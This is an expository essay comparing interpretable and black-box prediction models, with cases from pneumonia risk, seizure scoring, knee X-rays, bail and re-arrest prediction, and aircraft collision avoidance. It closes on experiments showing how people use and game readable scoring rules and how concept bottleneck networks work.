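In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the project chose logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on another.

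It did so because another program, which learned readable rules, had concluded that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive.

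Accuracy scores could not reveal the fault because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care. Suppose 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25 percent would die without it. On held-out records, a model that predicts a 5 percent risk of death for these patients has an expected squared error of 0.0475, while a model that predicts 25 percent has an expected squared error of 0.0875. The dangerous model scores better, and more records of the same kind would only make that result more certain.

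The developers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have rated them as low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

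Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which records 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. They used an additive model with a few pairwise terms, a forerunner of the EBM. They also tried this kind of model on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUCs.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
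|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting program | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table omits the 1990s network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86, so the additive model nearly matched it.

The model's asthma term again showed a lower risk. A doctor who saw this could set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds that nobody noticed the chest-pain problem in the 1990s because the rule-learning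 program had learned no rule about it. The rules had revealed one fault, and the 56-term model revealed others that they hadn't. If people want a readable model so that they can find its faults, the shortest one isn't necessarily the best.

Doctors can still miss errors in a model they can read, or struggle to correct them. A doctor has to recognise for herself that a curve slopes the wrong way, because nothing in the model marks it as wrong. Her correction to the asthma curve is then an educated guess, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The readmission model also has 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues explain it by showing the six most influential terms for each of three patients. This is a reasonable way to explain a prediction, but it could easily miss a dangerous term that affects few people.

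### A seizure score for intensive care

Patients in intensive care can have seizures without convulsions, which doctors detect with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive, so doctors need to know who is most at risk. Many use 2HELPS2B, a scorecard whose points they can add up at the bedside. Rudin and medical collaborators built it with RiskSLIM. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* describes its six items, a history of seizures and five EEG patterns, and cites several studies that validated it in critically ill patients.

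The validation studies indicate that this score predicts seizures well enough to be useful. They don't establish that a scorecard can match a black box, though advocates of interpretable models often cite the score as proof of that. To find out what doctors give up by using it, researchers would have to train a larger model on the same recordings. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* has since examined whether the score also predicts recovery and death in hospital.

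Better prediction may also help patients less than hoped. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that assigned 364 patients to either continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous recording detected more seizure activity, but about the same number of patients in each group had died after six months.

The score is simple partly because a trained reader does the difficult work before a doctor counts the points. The reader identifies the five patterns in the recording, using definitions that a professional society has standardised. Anything in the recording without an agreed name can't add to the score. For seizures, these omissions may matter little, but a study of knee X-rays suggests that such omissions can be large and can mainly affect one group.

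### Knee pain that the X-ray grade misses

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and is based on visible signs such as bony growths and a narrowed joint. Doctors can learn the scale and check one another's grades. Its developers worked decades ago with white British patients.

Black Americans report more knee pain than other patients with the same osteoarthritis grade. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure. A 2021 study tested these explanations with X-rays and pain reports from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each person's reported pain from the X-ray alone.

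Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on a 100-point pain scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade, so the grade accounted for 9 percent of the original gap. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points. The network score also accounted for more of the pain gaps by income and education than the grade did.

| Gap in reported pain | Explained by the grade | Explained by the network |
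|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

This matters for knee replacement because, although the formal guideline requires only evidence of damage on the X-ray, patients with higher grades are more likely to get the operation in practice. The researchers simulated a rule that offered surgery to people with both severe pain and a severe X-ray. They compared the standard grade with the network's measure, labelling the same number of X-rays as severe under each. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11 percent with the standard grade to 22 percent with the network. The share of their knees that were severely painful but did not qualify fell from 51 to 40 percent.

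The loss comes from making the measure readable by people. A grade that people can apply by eye has to consist of signs they can name, and its designers could name only what they had noticed in their patients. Knees that differ in other ways get the same grade, just as a simple rule puts different applicants in one cell in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem. Black patients lost most from this grouping, and their doctors may have looked in the wrong place for the cause of their pain.

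But the network and the grade differ in more than legibility. The network was trained on pain reports, while the grade is meant to describe disease. The network was also trained on a more diverse group of patients. When the researchers trained it without any Black patients, it explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large diverse samples. A fairer comparison would use a readable score fitted to the same pain reports. Radiologists already record 18 other features of these X-rays, which together with the grade account for 73 percent of the variation in the network's score. A scorecard built from them might explain a good part of what the standard grade misses, so the difference between 9 and 43 percent probably overstates the loss due to legibility alone.

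The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows which features of the X-rays the network uses. This is a serious problem because networks can pick up patterns that have nothing to do with the knee. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) reports that the same type of network, applied to the same X-ray collection, could identify the clinic an image came from with over 95 percent accuracy. Dartmouth Health describes models that used these X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. If clinics differ in both the race of their patients and the pain those patients report, a network could explain part of the racial gap in pain just by recognising the clinic.

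The 2021 researchers checked whether their network relied on features specific to one site and found no sign that it did. It also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial and income groups. That makes a shortcut less likely, though no one can rule it out by reading the model. The network accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grade, and the study has no data on whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery. The results are a good reason to stop treating the standard grade as the full measure of a damaged knee, but they don't yet justify letting the network choose who gets an operation.

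### Re-arrest scores and short rules

The formula behind COMPAS is secret, but anyone can read the three-line rule list that CORELS found for the same Florida defendants. The list predicts re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS make errors at similar rates, and Coston and colleagues' two-input regressions do about as well.

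Large models predict rearrest little better than simple ones because most of what decides the outcome happens after the prediction. A defendant may find a job, fall out with a neighbour or happen to meet a police patrol, and none of this is in the file. Rudin expects simple models to do well in such noisy conditions.

Equal accuracy did not settle whether the scores were fair. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was far more likely to give a high score to Black defendants who stayed out of trouble than to white defendants who did. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both statements can be true, as in the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, and the reason has nothing to do with a model's size. If p is a group's re-arrest rate, t is the share of re-arrested people whom the model flagged, and v is the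 share of flagged people who are re-arrested, then

share of other people flagged by mistake = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

Suppose that in each of two groups, a model flags 60 percent of the people who are later re-arrested, and 60 percent of the people it flags are re-arrested. A flag then implies the same chance of re-arrest in both groups. If half of one group is re-arrested, the model wrongly flags 40 percent of the rest of that group. If 30 percent of the other group is re-arrested, it wrongly flags 17 percent of the rest. As long as re-arrest rates differ and predictions are imperfect, equalising the rates of wrong flags means giving up equality in one of the other two measures. The noise that lets a three-line rule compete with COMPAS also keeps predictions imperfect, so both face this conflict.

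The short rule gives defendants something more specific to challenge than a COMPAS score does. Anyone can see that the rule treats a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman with the same record, and can object to that.

The records limit both kinds of model because they show arrests, not crimes. Suppose one in five people released in each of two neighbourhoods commits an offence, and the police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The re-arrest rates are then 10 and 5 percent, and any model fitted to them will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. Prior arrests, which the models use as inputs, are distorted in the same way. As with the asthma patients, testing on more records of the same kind would make the mistake look correct, and a readable model helps only if someone who understands policing examines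 it.

### A bail checklist with two questions

Missed court dates are a cleaner outcome than arrests, since the court itself records who turns up. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, used them to design a checklist for bail. They had 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences from a large American city between 2010 and 2015. Judges there may consider only whether a defendant will return to court and not whether he is dangerous. The checklist asks about two things:

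| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

If the court releases everyone with a score below 10.5, a 40-year-old who has missed two court dates scores 10 and is released. A 25-year-old who has missed one scores 12 and has to post bail, though he would score only 10 a year later with the same record.

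Jung and colleagues compared the checklist with a random forest that used 64 facts about each case. Across the possible cut-offs, releasing the same share of defendants led to nearly the same rate of missed court dates with either method. Both did better than the judges. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges set bail for about 310, and 133 missed a court date. With the checklist, the court would set bail for about 160, and an estimated 136 would miss a date. The improvement comes partly from consistency. Some judges released over 90 percent of defendants and others only half, and judges released young people who had missed four or more dates about as often as older people who had missed one.

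The figure of 136 is an estimate because the records can't show what people would have done if the judge had decided differently. Jung and colleagues used a statistical model to predict those outcomes, then tested how far the result would shift if judges had noticed something about defendants that the records omit. A hidden trait that doubled the odds of release, and also doubled or halved the odds of missing court, typically moved the estimate by half a percentage point. Tripling the odds moved it by about one point. The advantage over the judges remains clear under this test. The near-tie with the random forest is a little less certain because the same statistical model supplies the missing outcomes for both, so the comparison omits any benefit the forest gains from patterns that model doesn't capture.

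Judges may not be using much more information than the checklist. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites 2001 research by Dhami and Ayton in which decision trees with only a few cues accurately reproduced British bail decisions. But the paper argues that judges should keep their discretion where morally relevant facts are missing from the data. For example, a checklist based only on age and missed court dates would require bail from a young man who missed court because he was in hospital.

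A rule that scores only the risk of a missed court date would need a second score in many places. Judges ordinarily weigh the risk of a new crime as well, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which describes a field experiment with a score for each risk. Predicting new crime brings back the problem with arrest records. Only experiments can show how judges respond to such a score.

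### From written rules to a computed table

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS II that orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends both flight paths in a straight line, and if the aircraft will soon pass too near each other, it works out whether climbing or descending would leave more space. It assumes the pilot will react after five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of the force of gravity. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough room.

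Those steps fit in a paragraph, but the complete rules are long and have many exceptions. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a 2010 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop TCAS, says that TCAS includes rules "whose justification has been lost". So engineers could read every rule and still not know why some were there.

The assumption about pilots proved dangerous in 2002, when two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted TCAS, and the rules did not let TCAS reverse its order to the other aircraft. Engineers later added a fix for that situation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) argue in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that such fixes can't make the system robust in general, and they describe its intended successor, ACAS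 X.

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of numbers. To compute the table, engineers first specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, including pilots who respond late. They also assign a large cost to a near collision and small costs to alerts and reversals. A program then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates for each situation

expected cost = lowest value, over all possible advice, of (cost of the advice + average expected cost of the situations that could follow)

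Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a near collision and 5 to an alert. If the risk of a near collision is 2 percent without an alert and 0.2 percent with one, the expected penalty is 20 without an alert and 7 with one, so the system alerts the pilot. If the risk without an alert is only 0.1 percent, the expected penalty is 1, which is below the penalty of 5 for the alert itself, so the system does not issue one. The real calculation may cover 10 million situations, but it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

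Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in simulations. ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision by 47 percent and gave 40 percent fewer alerts overall. It gave 56 percent fewer alerts when aircraft were deliberately and safely flying 500 feet apart vertically, and 78 percent fewer when they were 1,000 feet apart. Fewer unneeded alerts may also improve safety indirectly. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that only 65 to 70 percent of pilots obey TCAS orders and that studies link false alarms to disobedience.

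The new system did worse than TCAS in one situation, when aircraft approached parallel runways side by side. It gave 38 percent more alerts because the engineers had not included such approaches in their model of the airspace. They could trace the problem without reading the table because the assumptions behind it were readable. They could also plot parts of the table, and one plot showed that ACAS X sometimes waits when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, but the delay makes sense because a few seconds later it may be clear which aircraft will be higher.

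The 47 percent applies to an early prototype. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson describe further tuning to make the advice more acceptable to pilots. The Air Current now reports a 20 percent reduction in collision risk and 65 percent fewer nuisance alerts, but doesn't say where the figures come from. Simulations that include sensor errors and variation in pilots' responses often estimate a higher risk of a near collision than conventional simulations do, and the difference is consistently larger for ACAS X than for TCAS. The advantage of ACAS X in real flights may therefore be smaller than the early tests suggested.

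### Approving a system that nobody can read through

Engineers tested ACAS X mainly by running it. Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters, generated many more from a statistical model of American airspace, simulated errors by pilots and controllers, and used the extreme cases that earlier engineers had designed for TCAS. After each round, experts reviewed the results and asked for changes. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) also describes a learning program that searched for the most likely ways a near collision could occur with prototypes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its developers reported the failures they found to the ACAS X team.

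*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that none of these tests can prove the system is safe, because they do not cover every possible encounter. Checking the table directly isn't feasible either, because there are at least half a trillion cases, according to Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They instead prove theorems about regions of space. If an aircraft stays inside a certain region while its pilot follows the advice, no near collision can occur, even if the other aircraft manoeuvres unhelpfully within set limits. Engineers can then check the table's advice against these regions. The proofs are readable, unlike the table, but they depend on the assumed limits on how sharply each aircraft can manoeuvre.

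The FAA approved a technical standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2020, but this is less than full certification. According to The Air Current, the agency had not certified any commercial unit by early 2026. A manufacturer quoted in AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) expects airlines to start using ACAS Xa between 2035 and 2040, because current rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types. It therefore has no performance record in airline service yet.

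A collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, has increased the pressure to move faster. The airliner's TCAS warned the crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before impact but gave no order to climb or descend, because it withholds such orders close to the ground. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents simulations by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash. ACAS Xa would have given the warning eight seconds earlier, but this computed system inherited TCAS's hand-written altitude limit on orders. Lowering that limit to 300 feet brought the biggest improvement, reducing the simulated risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent.

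The board wants the FAA to require ACAS X on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. Congress was still reconciling two bills in June 2026, AIN reported. One of them would set up a committee to recommend requirements for ACAS Xa, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*.

### What selected cases can prove

These cases are well known because their results are striking, so they can't show how often readable models do better or worse than complex ones. Jung and colleagues' paper shows how misleading a single case can be. Their two-question checklist for bail matched the random forest, but when they built similar rules, with at most five inputs, for 22 public datasets, the rules averaged an AUC of 0.87 and the random forest 0.92.

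The theory they offer to explain their success also allows for large losses. They treat simplification as adding random error to a model's scores, which gives

AUC of the simple rule = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the added error divided by the variance of the original scores within each outcome group. They describe the two AUCs as comparable when γ is 1 or less. But at γ = 1, a full model with an AUC of 0.75 drops to 0.68. With γ at 0.25 it drops only to 0.73. A developer has to measure γ on her own data to know which of these to expect.

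A single case can still disprove a general claim. The bail checklist shows that a rule short enough to memorise need not predict worse than a large model, at least not by a margin detectable in 165,000 cases. The knee study shows that a measure can be clear, standardised and widely trusted and still miss much of what matters to one group.

The cases also suggest when people need to read a model and when they can rely on testing it. The pneumonia records did not include what would have happened to asthma patients without intensive care, so only someone who read the model could find the fault. Aviation engineers could simulate millions of encounters, including ones that had never happened, and so find faults in a table that nobody could read. Lending and bail are closer to the pneumonia case, because their records also omit what would have happened under a different decision.

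## Experiments on how people use and exploit simple models

The researchers who found the asthma fault in the pneumonia model were specialists looking for faults. A legibility mandate also relies on loan officers, caseworkers and applicants, who usually have one case in front of them and little time. Experiments show that ordinary people can learn to predict what a very small model will do, but they don't show that people make better decisions with it. Applicants can also use a readable rule to work out how to change their scores, and a field experiment in Kenya measured how much accuracy can be lost as a result.

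### Estimating apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 Americans recruited online. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. For some, the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight facts. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its prediction. Both models gave the same rounded price for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

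The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each of the four versions of the model and 250 with no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for 12 more, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two weights guessed the model's predictions best, while those who could see all eight did worse than even those who saw none. An additive model with 23 curves would presumably be harder still to predict, so the benefit of showing people how a model works may be limited to very small models.

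Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done best to accept its price. Yet those who saw the two weights strayed from its predictions about as far as those with the hidden eight-input model. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, checked this with a different measure, in which participants gave an estimate before and after seeing the model's:

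weight of advice = change in the person's estimate / (model's prediction − first estimate), ignoring signs

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the prediction. The average weight again did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one.

The researchers tested whether people would catch a large mistake by inventing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment much too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

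The third experiment did not repeat this result, possibly because its participants had priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the weights had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this with another 800 people, some of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but did about as well as the others when they had it. An employer could ask staff for their own view first and flag unusual cases just as easily with a black box as with a simple rule.

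The participants were laypeople who received a flat fee and lost nothing if their estimates were bad, so a loan officer might examine a model more carefully. The researchers designed the apartment with three bathrooms by reading the model's weights and working out where it would fail. Reading a model in advance to find its weak points may therefore be useful even if showing it to everyone who handles a case is not.

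### Tests with teachers and property workers

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited people more like the intended users. In one study, 168 people who worked in schools used models that predict which Portuguese students will fail. In the other, 168 people from the property business used models that predict which houses near Seattle will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest, with or without a SHAP explanation.

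Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the model's most important input. The interpretable models as a group did not differ significantly from the black boxes on either task. School staff were best at predicting the random forest shown without an explanation, while property workers were best at predicting it when it came with one. People often named the wrong input for the decision tree because they assumed the question at the top was the most important.

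This is weaker evidence against readable models than it may seem. All participants, including those with a black box, got an overview showing how much each input mattered, so the black box was not completely opaque. Each person made only one yes-or-no prediction per model, and random guessing would get about half of those right. With 160 answers for each kind of model in each study, the studies could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that the wording of the second task confused some people. They suggest that too much information confuses users, as in the apartment experiments, but their paper is inconsistent about whether people found the interpretable models significantly more confusing.

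They conclude that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that a black box can sometimes be best on both. In both studies, the best black box beat the best interpretable model by less than a point in overall accuracy. The gap was larger among the quarter of houses that the model ranked highest, which is as many as the tax assessors in their scenario could inspect. Of the houses that XGBoost put in that quarter and predicted to be expensive, 85 percent were, compared with 78 percent for the decision tree. But the participants never saw XGBoost. They worked with a random forest, which also scored 78 percent, so the black box that people understood was no better than the tree on this measure.

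A person can know what a model usually does without knowing how it works. For many jobs that may be enough, though not for finding an unexpected fault like the asthma one.

### Doctors with and without explanations

Recent experiments with doctors mostly use medical images and usually compare a black box alone with the same black box plus an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists judged skin lesions both ways. The average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on other lesions rose from 79.9 percent with predictions alone to 82.7 percent with explanations. The gain was statistically significant, though only 34 of the doctors improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

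The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time working alone, 87.7 percent with a model's predictions, and 88.5 percent when the model also highlighted the parts of the image that influenced it. Most of the benefit came from the predictions, and the further gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. The two experiments don't really contradict each other, since a true gain of one or two points would be consistent with both.

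Neither experiment gave doctors a model they could read, so the results are better evidence about post-hoc explanations than about simple rules. Doctors may not want to read such a model. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), an interview study about software that interprets heart recordings, most clinicians had no strong wish to know how an algorithm reached its answer if the algorithm was very accurate. One said of clinical practice, "I actually want to know less". A few disagreed, partly because an explanation could reveal an algorithm's weaknesses.

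### How applicants game a rule they can read

Applicants have a stronger reason than doctors to study a rule. The five-line FICO scorecard adds two points if a lender has inquired about the applicant's credit in the past month. Suppose an applicant has those two points and three more for her risk estimate. Her total of 5 means a 50 percent risk of default, so the lender refuses her. If she knows the rule, she can wait a few weeks until the inquiry is more than a month old. She then scores 3, which means a 32 percent risk, and the lender approves her, even though waiting took little effort and did not improve her finances.

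If many people do this, the card becomes less accurate for everyone. Suppose 100 applicants score 3, of whom 32 will default, and another 100 score 5, of whom 50 will default. If everyone in the second group waits, 200 people will score 3, and 82 of them, or 41 percent, will default. The lender will have approved 50 more bad loans, and may then charge more to the borrowers who belonged at 3.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe such behaviour with a simple model. A rule rewards each unit of some behaviour by an amount β, and changing the behaviour by d units costs a person (c/2) × d². She keeps going until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives

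d = β / c

For example, suppose an app pays people 4 cents for each text they send because people who text more tend to be better borrowers. Someone with a c of 0.5 will send eight extra texts and raise her payment by 32 cents, while someone with a c of 2 will send two extra texts and gain 8 cents. If everyone had the same c, all payments would rise equally and the company could subtract the increase. Differences in c make predictions less accurate because the company can't distinguish people who naturally text a lot from people who find it easy to text more. Gaming can even improve predictions if the people who find it easiest are also the best borrowers.

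The formula also implies that short rules are easier to game than long ones, because spreading the weight over more inputs makes each one less worth faking. Suppose that calls are as informative as texts and as hard to fake, and that the app pays 2 cents for each text or call instead of 4 cents for texts alone. The person with a c of 0.5 now adds four texts and four calls and gains 16 cents, half as much as before. This assumes that the extra inputs are as good as the original one, which may not be true in practice.

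Keeping the rule secret offers only partial protection. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how an African phone lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day. A black box with a post-hoc explanation can also reveal part of its rule. If a lender honours an applicant's right to an explanation by telling her which change would have reversed its decision, she learns the part that matters most to her.

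### The Kenyan experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested disclosure on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded their phone use, as Kenyan lenders' apps do to score borrowers. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions about them. One weekly message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that the person had a high income. Other messages offered rewards for appearing to be intelligent or to have other traits.

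The researchers first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to measure how easily each could be changed. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and plain counts easier than complicated patterns, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day. This is a problem for simple rules, because plain counts are also the easiest inputs to explain.

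They then compared two kinds of rule, neither with more than three inputs. The standard kind came from LASSO, a regression method that drops weak inputs, and took no account of gaming. The robust kind chose its weights to minimise

average of (right payment − α − β × (natural behaviour + β/c))²

where α is a fixed payment. The formula therefore predicts how people will respond to the weights before it settles on them. For income, the standard rule paid 0.6 cents for each outgoing call and took off 0.4 cents for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the payment for calls but cut the penalty on texts to 0.1 cents, since texts are so easy to change.

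Each week the researchers randomly decided whether each participant saw the rule. Those who did got the formula in words and a calculator with sliders. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), people in focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the app used whole numbers, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls. The table shows the typical error in payments, averaged over all the traits.

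| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Disclosing the robust rule instead led to an error 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 percentage points) higher than that of the secret standard rule, and about 11 percent higher than that of the secret robust rule. The benefit of the robust rule is therefore fairly clear, but its size is not. For income alone, with fewer than 100 weekly observations per disclosed rule, the two rules did not differ significantly.

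Some participants could game the rules more easily than others. Those who described themselves as good with technology found it about 9 percent easier to change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Disclosing a rule can therefore move money towards people with more skill or spare time, even if the rule treats everyone alike.

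The experiment compared secret rules with disclosed ones, not simple models with complex ones, so the 23 percent doesn't measure what is lost by using a simple model. The figure also can't be applied directly to lending, because phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and a credit-bureau file contains things that are much harder to change than texting. A lender that wanted a robust rule would have to estimate how hard each input is to change, preferably by experiment. Björkegren and colleagues tried the cheaper method of asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond. The guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured difficulty, but in simulations they still improved the rule for one of two traits and did little harm to the rule for the other.

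### When changing behaviour is the aim

A lender may want applicants to respond to its rule. A borrower who pays down her debts to raise her score also becomes more likely to repay the next loan, which benefits them both. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, gives the example of an exam that leads students to study. The researchers left such cases out of their model, which assumes that changing a behaviour does not affect the outcome. Their estimate of the loss from disclosure would therefore be too high for a rule based on debts and late payments.

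Secrecy is a drawback when a rule is meant to guide behaviour. When the Kenyan participants knew only which trait the app was meant to detect, 61 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. When they could read the rule, 75 percent went in the direction it rewarded, although many individual estimates were imprecise. A borrower who doesn't know what counts against her could likewise put her effort into the wrong thing.

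But many changes are just concealment and leave people's actual circumstances the same. The 2020 paper cites research from Indonesia in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, to seem poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for welfare eligibility, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

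Even a single input can allow both real improvement and gaming. A borrower can reduce her card balance by spending less for six months, or by borrowing from a cousin the week before she applies. A rule that uses her average balance over a year would reward spending less far more than the last-minute loan, and it would be no harder to read. Lenders could go further and use only inputs that directly affect repayment, but they would lose any predictive value the other inputs add, and some of those inputs are hard to fake.

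## Neural networks built to be legible

Even Rudin, whose claim concerns noisy tables of data, does not propose a points scorecard for recognising birds or writing English. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) explain why decision trees fall short on such tasks. Each question in a tree concerns a single input, which works in a table because a column such as "months since last inquiry" means the same thing in every row. A pixel has no such fixed meaning. If the camera moves slightly, a pixel that showed a beak may show sky, although the bird is the same.

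A developer who wants a legible model for these tasks therefore has to change the neural network or how it is trained. Researchers have tried routing predictions through concepts that people can name, removing most of a network's connections, and training a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck network that identifies birds first scores a photograph on concepts such as "curved beak" or "red wing", then predicts the species from those scores alone, often by adding them up with weights. A birdwatcher can see which concepts led to the answer and correct a wrong score. A prototype network uses patches stored from training photographs instead of named concepts. It compares them with patches of the new photograph and predicts the species whose stored patches match best.

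Concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy, according to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). Some developers have recovered it by adding unnamed signals to the second step, but part of the prediction then depends on signals a person can't read.

Other concept networks are accurate without any obvious side channel. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated how. CUB, the standard test, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Widely used concept networks identify the species from 112 concepts more than 70 percent of the time. But the best ordinary classifier the team trained on the concepts that human annotators had recorded for each photograph was right only 37.5 percent of the time. The networks were probably using information that the named concepts don't contain.

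Standard practice gives every training photograph of a species the same concept labels, so a bird whose beak is hidden is still labelled "curved beak" if most photographs of its species show one. These shared labels disagree with the annotators on about 18 percent of the photograph-concept pairs. They also make it easy for a network to match every label by recognising the species first and then producing its usual features. The design is legible only when the network identifies the features first and uses them to infer the species.

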